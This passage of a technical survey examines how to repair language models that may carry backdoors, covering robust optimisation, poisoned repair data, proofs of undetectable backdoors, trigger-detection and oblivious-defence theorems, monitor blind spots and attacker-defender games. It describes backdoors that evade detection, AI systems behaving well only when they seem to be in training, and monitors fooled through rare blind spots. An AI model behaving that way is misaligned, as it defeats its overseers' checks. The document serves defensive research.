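They solved this by grouping the examples and letting only the weights of whole groups change. They tested it with simple linear classifiers on eight datasets. On a census dataset, ordinary training had an error rate of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% under the worst reweighting of the classes within the chosen radius. Robust training without groups left this worst-case error at 30.4%. Robust training with groups lowered it to 19.1%, but ordinary error rose to 18.7%. On a satellite image dataset, grouping by class did no better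 than ordinary training on worst-case error (39.6% against 39.5%). But when they merged the classes into two and used the original classes as groups, worst-case error was 50.5% with groups and 62.1% with ordinary training.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to neural networks. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of a list of known groups. The worst mixture always puts all its weight on the worst group, so the method minimises the largest group loss. One of the paper's datasets, Waterbirds, shows waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a model can score well on average by relying on the background. Another, CelebA, contains celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men. A third, MultiNLI, tests whether one sentence contradicts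 another, and words like "never" are a misleading clue.

The team trained each network either briefly or until it fitted almost all its training data. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of test examples.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, full (%) | Group training, full (%) | Ordinary training, stopped early (%) | Group training, stopped early (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
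| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

After full training, group training made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. A flexible network can fit every training example, so its training loss is close to zero in every group, and the worst group is no worse than the average. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as a general failure to improve, although the Waterbirds result rose by 17 points. Stopping early forced the networks to make trade-offs between groups, so the objective mattered a lot. Group training then lowered average accuracy by one to three points compared with ordinary training stopped at the same time.

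A defender could use types of simulated attack as the groups. But repairs often push attack success close to zero on every trigger they train on, and then it hardly matters whether the defender minimised the average or the maximum. Group training is more likely to help when something stops the model from fitting everything, such as a penalty on changes to its ordinary behaviour. Rare types also need extra care. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test images for the smallest group, but by 1.0 point for the largest. The set also contains only mixtures of known groups, so it excludes new types of trigger.

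### When the repair data are poisoned

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish the two fields by when the data changes. Distributionally robust optimisation is used to prepare for a change that comes after the decision, so it assumes the worst case. Robust statistics is used to undo contamination that came before the decision, so it can optimistically look for the most favourable cleaned-up version of the data.

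A backdoor involves both, because the attacker contaminates the data before the repair and the triggers arrive after it. If the repair data still contain poisoned examples, a pessimistic objective could train the backdoor back in. A model that behaves well has a large loss on a poisoned example, and a divergence ball gives large losses more weight. Suppose 10 of 1,000 repair examples are poisoned. They make up 1% of the ordinary average, but if they have the largest losses, they make up 20% of the average over the worst 5%.

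*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) addresses corrupted training data and distribution shift together. An attacker inspects the clean training data and replaces a fraction ε of it with arbitrary data. The learner sees only the corrupted data but must do well on the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the clean data. For the losses studied, this worst-case problem is equivalent to minimising the average loss plus a penalty on large weights. The paper's algorithm solves it using a method for estimating averages that resists outliers. With enough data, the resulting robust loss is within a constant times √ε of the best achievable.

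They also show why it is risky to handle both problems with a single ambiguity set. One earlier method did this, and when they reduced the allowed shift to zero, it became a version of conditional value at risk, which is sensitive to the outliers the method was meant to resist.

The guarantee covers models such as logistic regression, where the loss is convex and depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. Language models don't meet these conditions. For now, a defender should probably treat the result as a reason to clean the repair data before applying a robust objective.

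### Robust objectives in language models

Researchers have started to use distributionally robust objectives to train language models on human preferences. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) developed two robust versions of direct preference optimisation, one with a Wasserstein set and one with a KL set. They were concerned that preferences vary between regions and groups and change over time, while the training data stay fixed. Both versions substantially improved alignment when preferences shifted. *TPO* (October 2026) proposed a set with three levels, covering changes in the mix of groups, the prompts and the preferences. According to the paper, earlier robust methods did not model the three together.

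These methods deal with honest disagreement between people. Nobody seems to have published a study applying a distributionally robust objective directly to removing backdoors from a language model. The gap looks easy to fill, because Sheshadri and colleagues already used direct preference optimisation as a baseline for backdoor removal, and someone could substitute a robust version. The KL version would have trouble with triggers that are missing from the preference data, and the Wasserstein version would help only if its distance allowed triggers to be added to prompts.

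Recent repair experiments could also supply the groups. In one test in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, a model had three backdoors, triggered by a nonsense string, a Shakespearean style and a type of sentence structure. Planting and removing a fourth, known backdoor substantially reduced the success rates of all three. A defender could choose settings for such a method by its result on the type it repairs least well instead of its average result, although this wouldn't protect against another type that behaves differently from these three.

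### Choosing the radius without real attacks

Statisticians have good rules for choosing a radius when the only problem is a limited sample. One is to make the ball just large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. Blanchet and colleagues explain that this can be far too cautious for Wasserstein balls. The required radius shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the radius for a million samples is only about 13% smaller than for one sample. A less cautious rule makes the ball just large enough to contain some distribution whose best decision is also best for the true distribution.

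Under either rule, the radius shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A defender with a billion clean prompts would therefore choose a tiny radius, even though the prompts contain no information about whether someone planted a backdoor. Blanchet and colleagues say that choosing the set for an unknown shift is "not purely a statistical problem", because it also depends on how much risk the decision maker will accept.

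Newer rules for setting the radius have the same limitation. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) increases the radius until the predicted worst-case loss is at least the actual average loss in a target share of sampled batches. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius near a high quantile of past forecast errors. A defender has no batches of real attacks for the first rule and no record of past forecast errors for the second.

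*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) is closer to the defender's situation, because it assumes no data is available from the new environment. It calculates the radius from estimates of how likely each feature is to change, and its classifier still did well when these estimates were imprecise. But the defender must then guess probabilities instead of a radius, and an attacker can choose a change that the defender considers unlikely.

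Another option is robust satisficing, which doesn't require a radius. The decision maker names an acceptable expected loss, then picks the option whose loss exceeds it most slowly as the true distribution moves away from the prior. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares this with distributionally robust optimisation. The paper's error bounds favour using a radius when the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't, and can favour satisficing when the direction is known but the size is very uncertain. A defender mainly worried about underestimating hidden triggers is arguably in the second situation.

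In the running example, with total variation distance, a defender whose limit on expected loss is at least 13.4 but less than 30 should use broad unlearning. With a stricter limit, only the patch qualifies, and with a limit of 30 or more, replacement is the safest choice. An organisation may well find it easier to agree on an acceptable loss than on a radius.

A defender who does use a radius can at least check how precise it needs to be. With the original three attacks, broad unlearning is best over a wide range of settings for each type of set:

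| Ambiguity set | Meaning of the setting | Broad unlearning is best |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball | Divergence from the prior | From 0.06 to 0.92 |
| Conditional value at risk | Share of worst cases to average | From 15.6% to 57.5% |
| Contamination | Probability that the prior is irrelevant | From 0.13 to 0.62 |

The contamination setting is probably the easiest to discuss with people who don't know the mathematics. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the prior is worthless can see from the table that broad unlearning is best at both 20% and 30%, so they don't need to defend the exact figure. But if the set includes the unlisted fourth attack, the patch is best at 20% and replacement is best at 30%. The defender should therefore settle which attacks belong in the set, and which repairs would work against them, before spending much time on the radius.

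## Can any repair be guaranteed against every hidden trigger?

The running example assumes that broad unlearning halves the harm from a hidden trigger. Experiments can support that figure for triggers researchers have tried, but a worst-case defender wants a bound that also covers triggers nobody has thought of. Only a proof can give such a bound. Theorists have proved a few, along with several limits on what any defender can do.

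### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved two results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. If a defender can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, an attacker can add a backdoor to any model so that the defender cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. If the defender can also read the weights, the attacker can still hide a backdoor from every efficient test, but the proof covers only certain simple networks with a single layer of random weights. Both results assume that some mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, as modern encryption does.

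The attacker in these constructions holds a secret key for altering any input slightly so that the model gives the output the attacker wants. In the version that queries can't detect, someone who has collected triggered inputs can't use them to make new ones. A backdoor like this would probably defeat Patcher, which relies on reusing the trigger from one reported prompt.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result for readable weights to neural networks in general, if the developer obfuscates the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data. A version for language models also assumes a way of hiding messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues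 describe their work as purely theoretical, and the kind of obfuscation these constructions need is still impractical.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need obfuscation. It plants backdoors in standard pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time and reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12 across three datasets, where guessing scores 0. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some models much more than in others.

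The proof compares the backdoored model with copies of the original model that have random noise in their weights but classify images the same way. A detector that never flags a clean model has to let these noisy copies pass. Telling them apart from the backdoored model is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, a statistical problem that researchers widely believe to be intractable. A defender who has the original file can compare it with the backdoored one, so the attack mainly threatens people who download a model and don't have the original.

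If every hidden trigger in the running example were of this kind, the probability of a hidden trigger would still be 10% after the detector flagged a model, so the test would be worthless.

Even so, the defender can get rid of an undetectable backdoor by replacing the model. Two papers from 2024 propose less demanding ways to make such a backdoor harmless. One method tests each input as it arrives, and the other computes a trustworthy answer without looking for a backdoor.

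### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, are interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for AI systems that behave well only when they seem to be in training. They model defence as a game about functions that answer yes or no. The model must belong to a known class of functions, F, and the game goes as follows:

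1. The defender commits to a detection strategy, and the attacker learns what it is.
2. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs, D, and an original function, f, from F.
3. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from D.
4. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function, f*, from F. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
5. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with an ordinary input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender can read the function in full and see its answers on random inputs, and must then accept or reject the input.

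The defender wins by accepting an ordinary input or rejecting the trigger, so guessing wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the attacker does. If such a strategy exists, a system that refuses to answer inputs the defender rejects would be fairly safe to use with the backdoor still in place.

The highest confidence that a defender can guarantee is

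max over strategies of min over D and f of the average over x* of min over f* of P(the defender wins)

The game therefore takes the worst case over functions and input distributions, but only the average over triggers.

How well the defender can do depends on ε and on the VC dimension of F, which measures how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label yes or no in every possible combination. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is above a cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single number either way, but none of them labels 3 yes and 5 no.

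For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. As the inputs get longer and the class changes with them, confidence tends to 1 exactly when ε = o(1/VC(F)), meaning that VC(F) × ε shrinks to zero. The defender does better against an attacker who changes less. In an inflexible class, a function that disagrees with f on the trigger and almost nowhere else has to be a strange one, and the defender can exploit that.

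### The voting argument

The winning strategy is to estimate what the original function would have answered. The defender labels a random sample of m − 1 inputs with the suspect function, then uses only those examples to predict the label of the input being tested. After repeating this with many fresh samples, the defender takes a majority vote of the predictions and rejects the input if the majority disagrees with the suspect function's answer.

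With clean labels, a prediction from a sample of size m is wrong with probability at most d/m, where d is the VC dimension, so larger samples give better predictions. But larger samples are also more likely to include an input whose label the attacker changed. The proof therefore sets m at about 1/(5ε), so that each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of containing a changed label and predictions from the untouched samples can outvote the rest.

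The strategy wrongly rejects an ordinary input with probability at most 2d/m. It wrongly accepts the trigger with probability at most 4d/m, plus a term that becomes negligible with enough votes. Ignoring that term, the two bounds average 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

Suppose the backdoored function differs from the original on one ordinary input in 100,000, and d is 10. Each vote then uses about 20,000 examples, and the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time. Getting the extra term down to 0.01% takes about 1,800 votes. The proof also gives a limit that no strategy can beat, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or one half if that is larger. With the same ε, the two bounds are:

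| VC dimension | The voting strategy guarantees at least | No strategy can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.85% | 99.996% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 50% (guessing) | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% (guessing) | 50% (guessing) |

### Why the trigger has to be random

The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can choose the trigger. For example, the class of functions that return yes for exactly one input and no for all others has a VC dimension of 1, so it should be very easy to defend. There are about a million possible 20-bit inputs, and any two functions in the class differ on only two of them. By the theorem, a defender facing a random trigger wins more than 99.99% of the time.

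Now suppose the attacker picks the trigger before choosing the original function. The attacker can choose an original that returns "yes" only on the trigger, and a backdoored version that returns "yes" only on another random input. In the backdoored case, the defender sees a function that returns "yes" on one random input, along with an input on which it returns "no". The defender almost always sees the same thing when given an ordinary function and an ordinary input. With a small adjustment for coincidences, the two cases become identical, so no strategy does better than guessing.

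The attacker has, in effect, removed an exception that belonged in the original function instead of adding one that didn't, and no one can tell from the finished model which happened. A random trigger prevents this because the attacker has to commit to f without knowing where the exception would need to go.

Real attackers choose their triggers, so the theorem applies directly only to an attacker whose method has to work for most inputs. This is roughly the position of someone who sells a way to get any loan application approved. The theorem does not directly cover an attacker who needs only a single secret phrase.

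### When the defender's computer is too slow

The voting strategy in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists whenever the class can be learned quickly from examples. But if secure obfuscation and one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no fast strategy can defend the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. The attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single input, and an efficient defender given both the circuit and that input will do almost no better than chance at recognising it as the trigger. Recognising a trigger at run time is therefore not always easier than finding it in advance.

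Some classes of model, such as decision trees, are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks features of the input one after another and gives the answer at the end of the branch it follows. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender can reject any input that ends up on an unusually long branch, because an attacker who changes the answer for very few inputs needs a long branch in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A tree of moderate size rarely sends a random input down such a branch. The test takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no retraining. It examines the mechanism that produced the answer, and Christiano and colleagues hope that researchers will find similar defences for richer classes.

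### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the input but assume the attacker can't control the population distribution, meaning the ordinary inputs and their correct labels. They compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, so that results wrap around after n − 1. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y safely, the defender picks a random number u and calculates

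P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

With n = 100, x = 37, y = 85 and u = 60, the inner calls should return 97 and 25, and the outer call should add them to get 22, which is 37 + 85 modulo 100. More than half the time, all three calls are right, so the defender repeats the calculation with new values of u and takes the most common answer. The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of repeats, apart from a small term that depends on n. The defender never looks for the wrong entries in P. Computer scientists call this technique random self-reduction, because it turns one particular problem into several random ones of the same kind.

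The example relies on the errors being scattered at random. An attacker could make P wrong on every calculation that starts with 37. When n is 100, that is only 1% of all inputs, but P(37, +, u) would then fail for every u. The paper's main results for numerical models deal with this by making each query, taken alone, look like a random draw from the population. An attacker can then spoil most queries only by also spoiling the model's overall accuracy, which the defender can check with a few correctly labelled examples.

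An older defence, randomised smoothing, queries the model at points close to the input and combines the answers. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and co-authors used a similar idea for models that meet a smoothness condition. This approach fails if an attacker corrupts the model's outputs throughout the neighbourhood of the chosen input, which barely affects overall accuracy.

### What the method can repair

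If the function is linear, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through the input and uses the suspect model's answers at those points to calculate what the answer at the input should be. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median result. For a polynomial of degree d, the same method uses d + 1 points on the line.

The method for Fourier-heavy functions repairs the whole model at once. Any function of n yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parity functions, each of which depends on whether the number of yeses in some group of inputs is odd or even. In a Fourier-heavy function, every nonzero weight has an absolute value of at least τ. An attacker can't hide or fake a weight that large without making the model noticeably less accurate. The defender therefore uses the suspect model only to identify which parity functions matter, and then estimates their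 weights from clean data. The proof assumes that the suspect model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², or 0.0025 if τ is 0.3.

| Correct labels are close to | The defender gets | Advantage over learning from scratch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function | A complete clean model | Polynomial time for functions of degree log n, where researchers conjecture that learning from random examples takes longer | Needs clean data |
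| A linear function | One clean answer at a time | No clean data, and a number of queries that doesn't depend on n | Errors grow by a factor of about n |
| A polynomial of degree d | One clean answer at a time | No clean data, and a number of queries proportional to d | Errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d |

All three results require the inputs to be spread evenly over the input space. The growth in errors is also a serious drawback. When n is 100, the basic method can guarantee a linear answer to within 1 unit only if the suspect model is accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs. If the defender has clean examples and the noise in the correct labels is harmless, a better method reduces the growth from about n to n^0.9 and stops the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

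For a repair to be "clean", Goldwasser and colleagues require its output to be essentially the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the defender started with. The output need not match that of the model before the attack. Even if an attacker designed the suspect model, that design then has almost no influence on what the user sees. For linear and polynomial functions, some influence remains within the margin of error.

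### Why some knowledge of the population is necessary

A repair is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model on clean data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method that only queries the suspect model can take substantially fewer resources than retraining for every population.

The argument starts from the case where the suspect model gives the correct label for every input. Repairing it then means learning the correct labels while being able to ask for the label of any input. A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman shows that this ability doesn't help in general. A learner with only random examples can take a large enough sample, treat it as the whole population, and use it to answer the questions of an algorithm that asks for labels. A repair method that worked for every population would therefore give an equally fast way to learn from scratch, apart from the time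 needed to collect and process the sample.

In the extreme case where the correct labels follow no pattern, a defender cannot infer some of them from the others, and querying the suspect model is no better than collecting examples. The proof does not establish whether a defender who reads the weights could do better.

The two 2024 papers make nearly opposite assumptions:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
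|---|---|---|
| Distribution of ordinary inputs | Attacker chooses | Nature chooses |
| Correct function | Attacker chooses from a known class | Nature chooses, possibly with noisy labels |
| Input that the attack targets | Random | Attacker chooses |
| Compromised model | Attacker chooses, within ε of the original | Attacker chooses any sufficiently accurate model |
| What the defender can use | The full model and its own labels | The model's answers and, for some results, clean examples |
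| What the defender must produce | A decision to accept or reject the input | An answer that the attacker could hardly influence |

Neither guarantee covers an attacker who controls both the population and the targeted input. A company that buys a finished model but has its own trustworthy data comes closer to meeting the assumptions of Goldwasser and colleagues. Those assumptions fail if the attacker also poisoned the data the company would use to check the model.

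### A small average error can hide a certain failure

The confidence in the trigger game is an average over random triggers. A strategy that wins 99.85% of the time could still fail every time on one trigger in a thousand, and an attacker who can choose the trigger would use one of those.

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) proves that this gap can be as wide as possible for a monitor that decides whether a language model should answer. For any average error above zero, however small, a monitor can achieve it while an attacker who targets its blind spot still succeeds with probability 1. The proof uses a monitor that approves everything and a test distribution in which the dangerous conversation is so rare that approving it hardly affects the average. The proof doesn't rely on cryptography, so a defender with unlimited computing power would have the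 same problem if they judged the monitor only by its average error.

A limit on the monitor's worst-case error gives protection. La Malfa and colleagues show that if the monitor misses each dangerous situation with probability at most δ, and refusing every request is always safe, then an attacker succeeds in a conversation of N turns with probability at most Nδ. With δ = 0.1% and 20 turns, that is at most 2%. But the guarantee requires δ to hold for every dangerous situation, including those the tests left out.

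A repair that cuts the average attack success rate to 1% on simulated triggers may have made every trigger work 1% of the time, or it may have disabled 99 triggers in a hundred and left the other working every time. The second outcome is much worse if an attacker knows the working trigger. Reporting the success rate for each trigger would distinguish the two outcomes, but only for triggers in the test.

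### What carries over to large language models

The separation between average and worst-case error doesn't depend on how a model works, so it applies to language models unchanged. The practical lesson of the undetectability results also applies to them, which is that a scan that finds no backdoor can't prove there isn't one. Those results don't show that most backdoors in language models are undetectable. Microsoft's scanner works because ordinary data poisoning leaves traces, and an attacker has to take special care to avoid leaving any. The practical attack by Choudhary and colleagues applies to image classifiers, and nobody seems to have proved a similar result for a standard language model without obfuscation.

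The positive guarantees carry over much less well to neural networks. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least about as large as its number of weights. With a VC dimension of one billion, the voting strategy guarantees 99% confidence only if the backdoored model differs from the original on fewer than about one ordinary input in 1.5 trillion. A trigger made of three odd words could be that rare, but planting it by training usually changes many other answers slightly. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, there may be no original model to compare with. Even if the models differed on few enough inputs, nobody could afford to train hundreds of copies of a language model to check one prompt.

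A version of the vote that uses less compute may still be useful. A defender could train a few small models on the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts and look more closely whenever their answers differ from the suspect model's. This method has no guarantee, and the answers would also differ on prompts that are just difficult.

Random self-reduction requires a defender to split a request into several random ones and combine the answers by arithmetic, which can't be done with a request for legal advice. Paraphrasing the prompt is a weaker substitute because the paraphrases stay close to the original, so an attacker whose trigger is a topic or a style could corrupt the answers to all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether common real-world data has enough structure for their method, and whether access to the weights would help. The method might already suit narrow tasks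 inside a larger system, such as arithmetic, where the right answers follow known rules.

No known repair that keeps the suspect weights of a general-purpose language model has been proven to work against every hidden trigger. In the hidden-trigger column of the running example, the defender can rely only on the loss for replacement, and only if the new model is trustworthy. The losses of 62 for the patch and 40 for broad unlearning can only be estimates, and an attacker who knows the repair may be able to raise both.

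## How does the choice change when the attacker anticipates the repair?

In the running example, the expected-case defender assigns a 10% probability to a hidden trigger whichever repair they choose. A fixed probability makes sense only if the choice of repair doesn't affect the attack. If attackers expect every defender to apply a light patch, they have a good reason to plant triggers that survive patching, and 10% may then be far too low.

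### Three timings

An attacker may have chosen the attack without considering the defender's method, perhaps because they poisoned the checkpoint before anyone invented the repair. The defender's choice doesn't affect such an attack, so a fixed prior suits this case, even if its probabilities are guesses.

An attacker may instead have foreseen the repair, because researchers had published it or most defenders use it. The weights are still fixed when the defender sees them, but the attacker chose them with the repair in mind. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences by redesigning attacks around them. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) shows that leading defences for regression models failed in this way.

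New attacks may also keep arriving. A company that repairs a downloaded checkpoint every week is choosing a policy for all of those repairs, and attackers can observe what happens to their earlier attempts.

Knowing the defence in advance doesn't always help the attacker. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, studied a detector that must decide which of two sources produced a sequence of symbols, while an attacker alters the sequence within a limit. If the detector relies only on how often each symbol appears, one attack is close to optimal for long sequences whichever decision rule the detector uses, so the attacker doesn't need to know the rule beforehand.

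The running example is similar if triggers take no effort to build. A hidden trigger does at least as much harm as a simple one under every repair, so the attacker may as well always plant it. If hidden triggers take more effort to build than simple ones, the best attack depends on the repair.

### Committing to a repair

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it and responds. Security agencies have used such games to schedule airport checkpoints, air marshals and coast guard patrols. Here the defender commits to a repair policy, and the attacker then decides what to plant. Suppose the attacker gains the residual harm H(θ, a) minus the cost k(a) of building the attack. The defender solves

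min over θ of L(θ, a*(θ)), where a*(θ) is the attack that maximises H(θ, a) − k(a)

In the running example, suppose building a simple trigger lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and building a hidden one lowers it by 32, in the same units as harm. An attacker who does nothing has a payoff of 0.

| Defender commits to | Attacker's gain from a simple trigger | Attacker's gain from a hidden trigger | Attacker's choice | Defender's loss |
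|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light patch | 10 − 1 = 9 | 60 − 32 = 28 | Hidden trigger | 62 |
| Broad unlearning | 2 − 1 = 1 | 30 − 32 = −2 | Simple trigger | 12 |
| Replacement | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 32 = −32 | No attack | 30 |

The defender should commit to broad unlearning. A hidden trigger would still cause 30 units of harm afterward, but that is no longer enough to make building one worthwhile for the attacker.

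The worst-case objective ignores the attacker's building costs, so a minimax defender replaces the model and loses 30, which is 18 more than necessary if the defender has estimated those costs correctly. But suppose the hidden trigger really costs 25. Under broad unlearning, the attacker then gains 5 by planting it, and the defender loses 40. The attacker switches to the hidden trigger once its cost falls below 29, so overestimating that cost by just over 10% is enough to make broad unlearning worse than replacement. Replacement loses 30 whatever the trigger costs, so minimax protects the defender against this mistake.

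The costs are also hard to estimate, partly because an attacker whose checkpoint reaches many users can spread the cost over all of them.

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose Stackelberg games for auditing training data that attackers may have poisoned. In these games, the auditor commits to a policy and the attacker sees it before acting. They acknowledge that in practice the attacker moves first and can learn only parts of the policy. They defend their assumption as cautious, because a policy that works when some of it leaks will probably also work in milder conditions.

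In the running example, though, this assumption is optimistic. With broad unlearning, the defender loses only 12 because the attacker anticipates it and gives up on the hidden trigger. An attacker who wrongly expects the patch will plant the hidden trigger, and the defender will lose 40. Deterrence therefore works only if the defender makes the policy public and attackers believe it.

### Several kinds of attacker

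A defender rarely knows which attacker they face. A Bayesian Stackelberg game, which Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) define in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, allows for several types of attacker with different payoffs. The defender commits, chance draws a type t with probability μ(t), and an attacker of that type makes their best response. In the notation used here, the defender solves

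min over θ of the sum over t of μ(t) L(θ, a_t(θ))

where a_t(θ) is the best attack for type t against repair θ. This is the expected-case objective with a prior over attackers instead of attacks.

Suppose 70% of models have no attacker, 20% have an attacker who can build a hidden trigger at a cost of 32, and 10% have one who can build it at a cost of 25. Both types of attacker plant a hidden trigger if the defender uses the patch, so the patch's expected loss is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 62 = 20.0. Under broad unlearning, only the attacker with the lower cost plants one, and the expected loss is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 40 = 13.4. The loss from replacement is 30, so broad unlearning has the lowest expected loss of the three.

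If these attackers expect broad unlearning, the mix is 70% no attack, 20% simple attacks and 10% hidden attacks, which is the running example's starting prior. A defender who estimated that prior perfectly from past attacks would conclude that the patch loses only 10.0, and would switch to it. Once attackers noticed the switch, the loss would rise to 20.0. So even an accurate record of past attacks can mislead a defender who is about to change policy.

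### Forecasting what the attacker will do

Standard game theory assumes that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs, or at least that both sides agree on how likely each type is. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider this doubtful in security, where attackers conceal information. They recommend adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender treats the attacker's decision as one more uncertain quantity to forecast:

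1. Model the attacker's problem: what they want, what they know and what they can do.
2. Put probability distributions on the attacker's preferences and beliefs, and draw many samples from them. For each sample, work out the best attack against each repair. The share of samples in which an attack comes out best is its forecast probability, p(a | θ).
3. Choose the repair with the smallest expected loss under these forecasts.

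Suppose the defender is sure there is an attacker but thinks a hidden trigger could cost the attacker anything from 20 to 40, with every value equally likely. Under broad unlearning, the attacker plants a trigger if it costs less than 29, which has a 45% chance of being true. The expected loss is then 0.45 × 40 + 0.55 × 12 = 24.6, while it is still 62 with the patch and 30 with replacement. Broad unlearning remains better than replacement as long as the probability of a cost below 29 is under about 64%, so the defender needs only a rough estimate of that probability.

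Forecasting the attack is harder if the attacker can't see the repair. The defender then has to guess what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender believes, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest stopping this chain of guesses when the defender has no more information to add, and using a deliberately vague distribution at that point.

Two of the same researchers have since applied the idea to training. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, train a model on a probability distribution of altered inputs. Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case in which the distribution puts all its probability on one attack and the method keeps a single estimate of the model's weights. They report that training on a distribution can also protect against quite different kinds of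 attack. Their attacker alters inputs at run time and plants nothing in the model, so a defender can't assume that this result carries over to backdoors.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Real attackers don't always choose their best option. In the quantal response model, an attacker chooses attack a with probability

exp(κ U(a)) / the sum over all attacks b of exp(κ U(b))

where U(a) is the attacker's gain from attack a and κ measures how rational they are. At κ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as κ grows they almost always choose the best attack.

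If building a hidden trigger reduces the attacker's payoff by 32, an attacker with κ = 1 responds to broad unlearning with a hidden trigger about 4% of the time, and the defender's expected loss is 12.5. The loss is 12 against a perfectly rational attacker and 20.7 against one who chooses at random. A careless attacker is more dangerous here because they may build a hidden trigger even when it leaves them worse off, but broad unlearning is still the best repair at every value of κ. If the reduction is 25, carelessness helps the defender, whose loss under broad unlearning is 40 against a perfectly rational attacker and 20.7 against a random one.

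Rahman, Sayed and colleagues tested what happens when a defender misjudges the attacker's rationality (*Beyond Best Response*, 2026). Their defender places decoys in a computer network, and the attacker chooses a machine to attack. They compared a plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker with plans designed for quantal response. In each of four versions of the game, they tried every combination of six assumed and six true levels of rationality. The quantal response plans did better in all 144 cases.

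The margins were often tiny. In one 16-machine version, the defender's score rose by 0.03 to 0.49 points from about −77.4, a gain of less than 1%. The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from a separate test of 25 payoff settings. In another version, the plan for a perfectly rational attacker had a predicted score of −63.1 but scored only about −80.

This happened because the usual Stackelberg solution leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets, then assumes the attacker will pick the one the defender would prefer. An attacker who makes even small mistakes spreads their attacks over all the tied targets. The quantal response plan covered almost the same machines but already allowed for such mistakes.

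The team also tried one fixed quantal response plan on 18 simulated attackers, including some that followed quite different rules. It did better than the usual plan against 12, about the same against two and slightly worse against four. The losses, of 0.12 to 0.24 points, came from attackers who concentrated on a single best target. They seem small compared with the protection the plan gives, at least in these networks.

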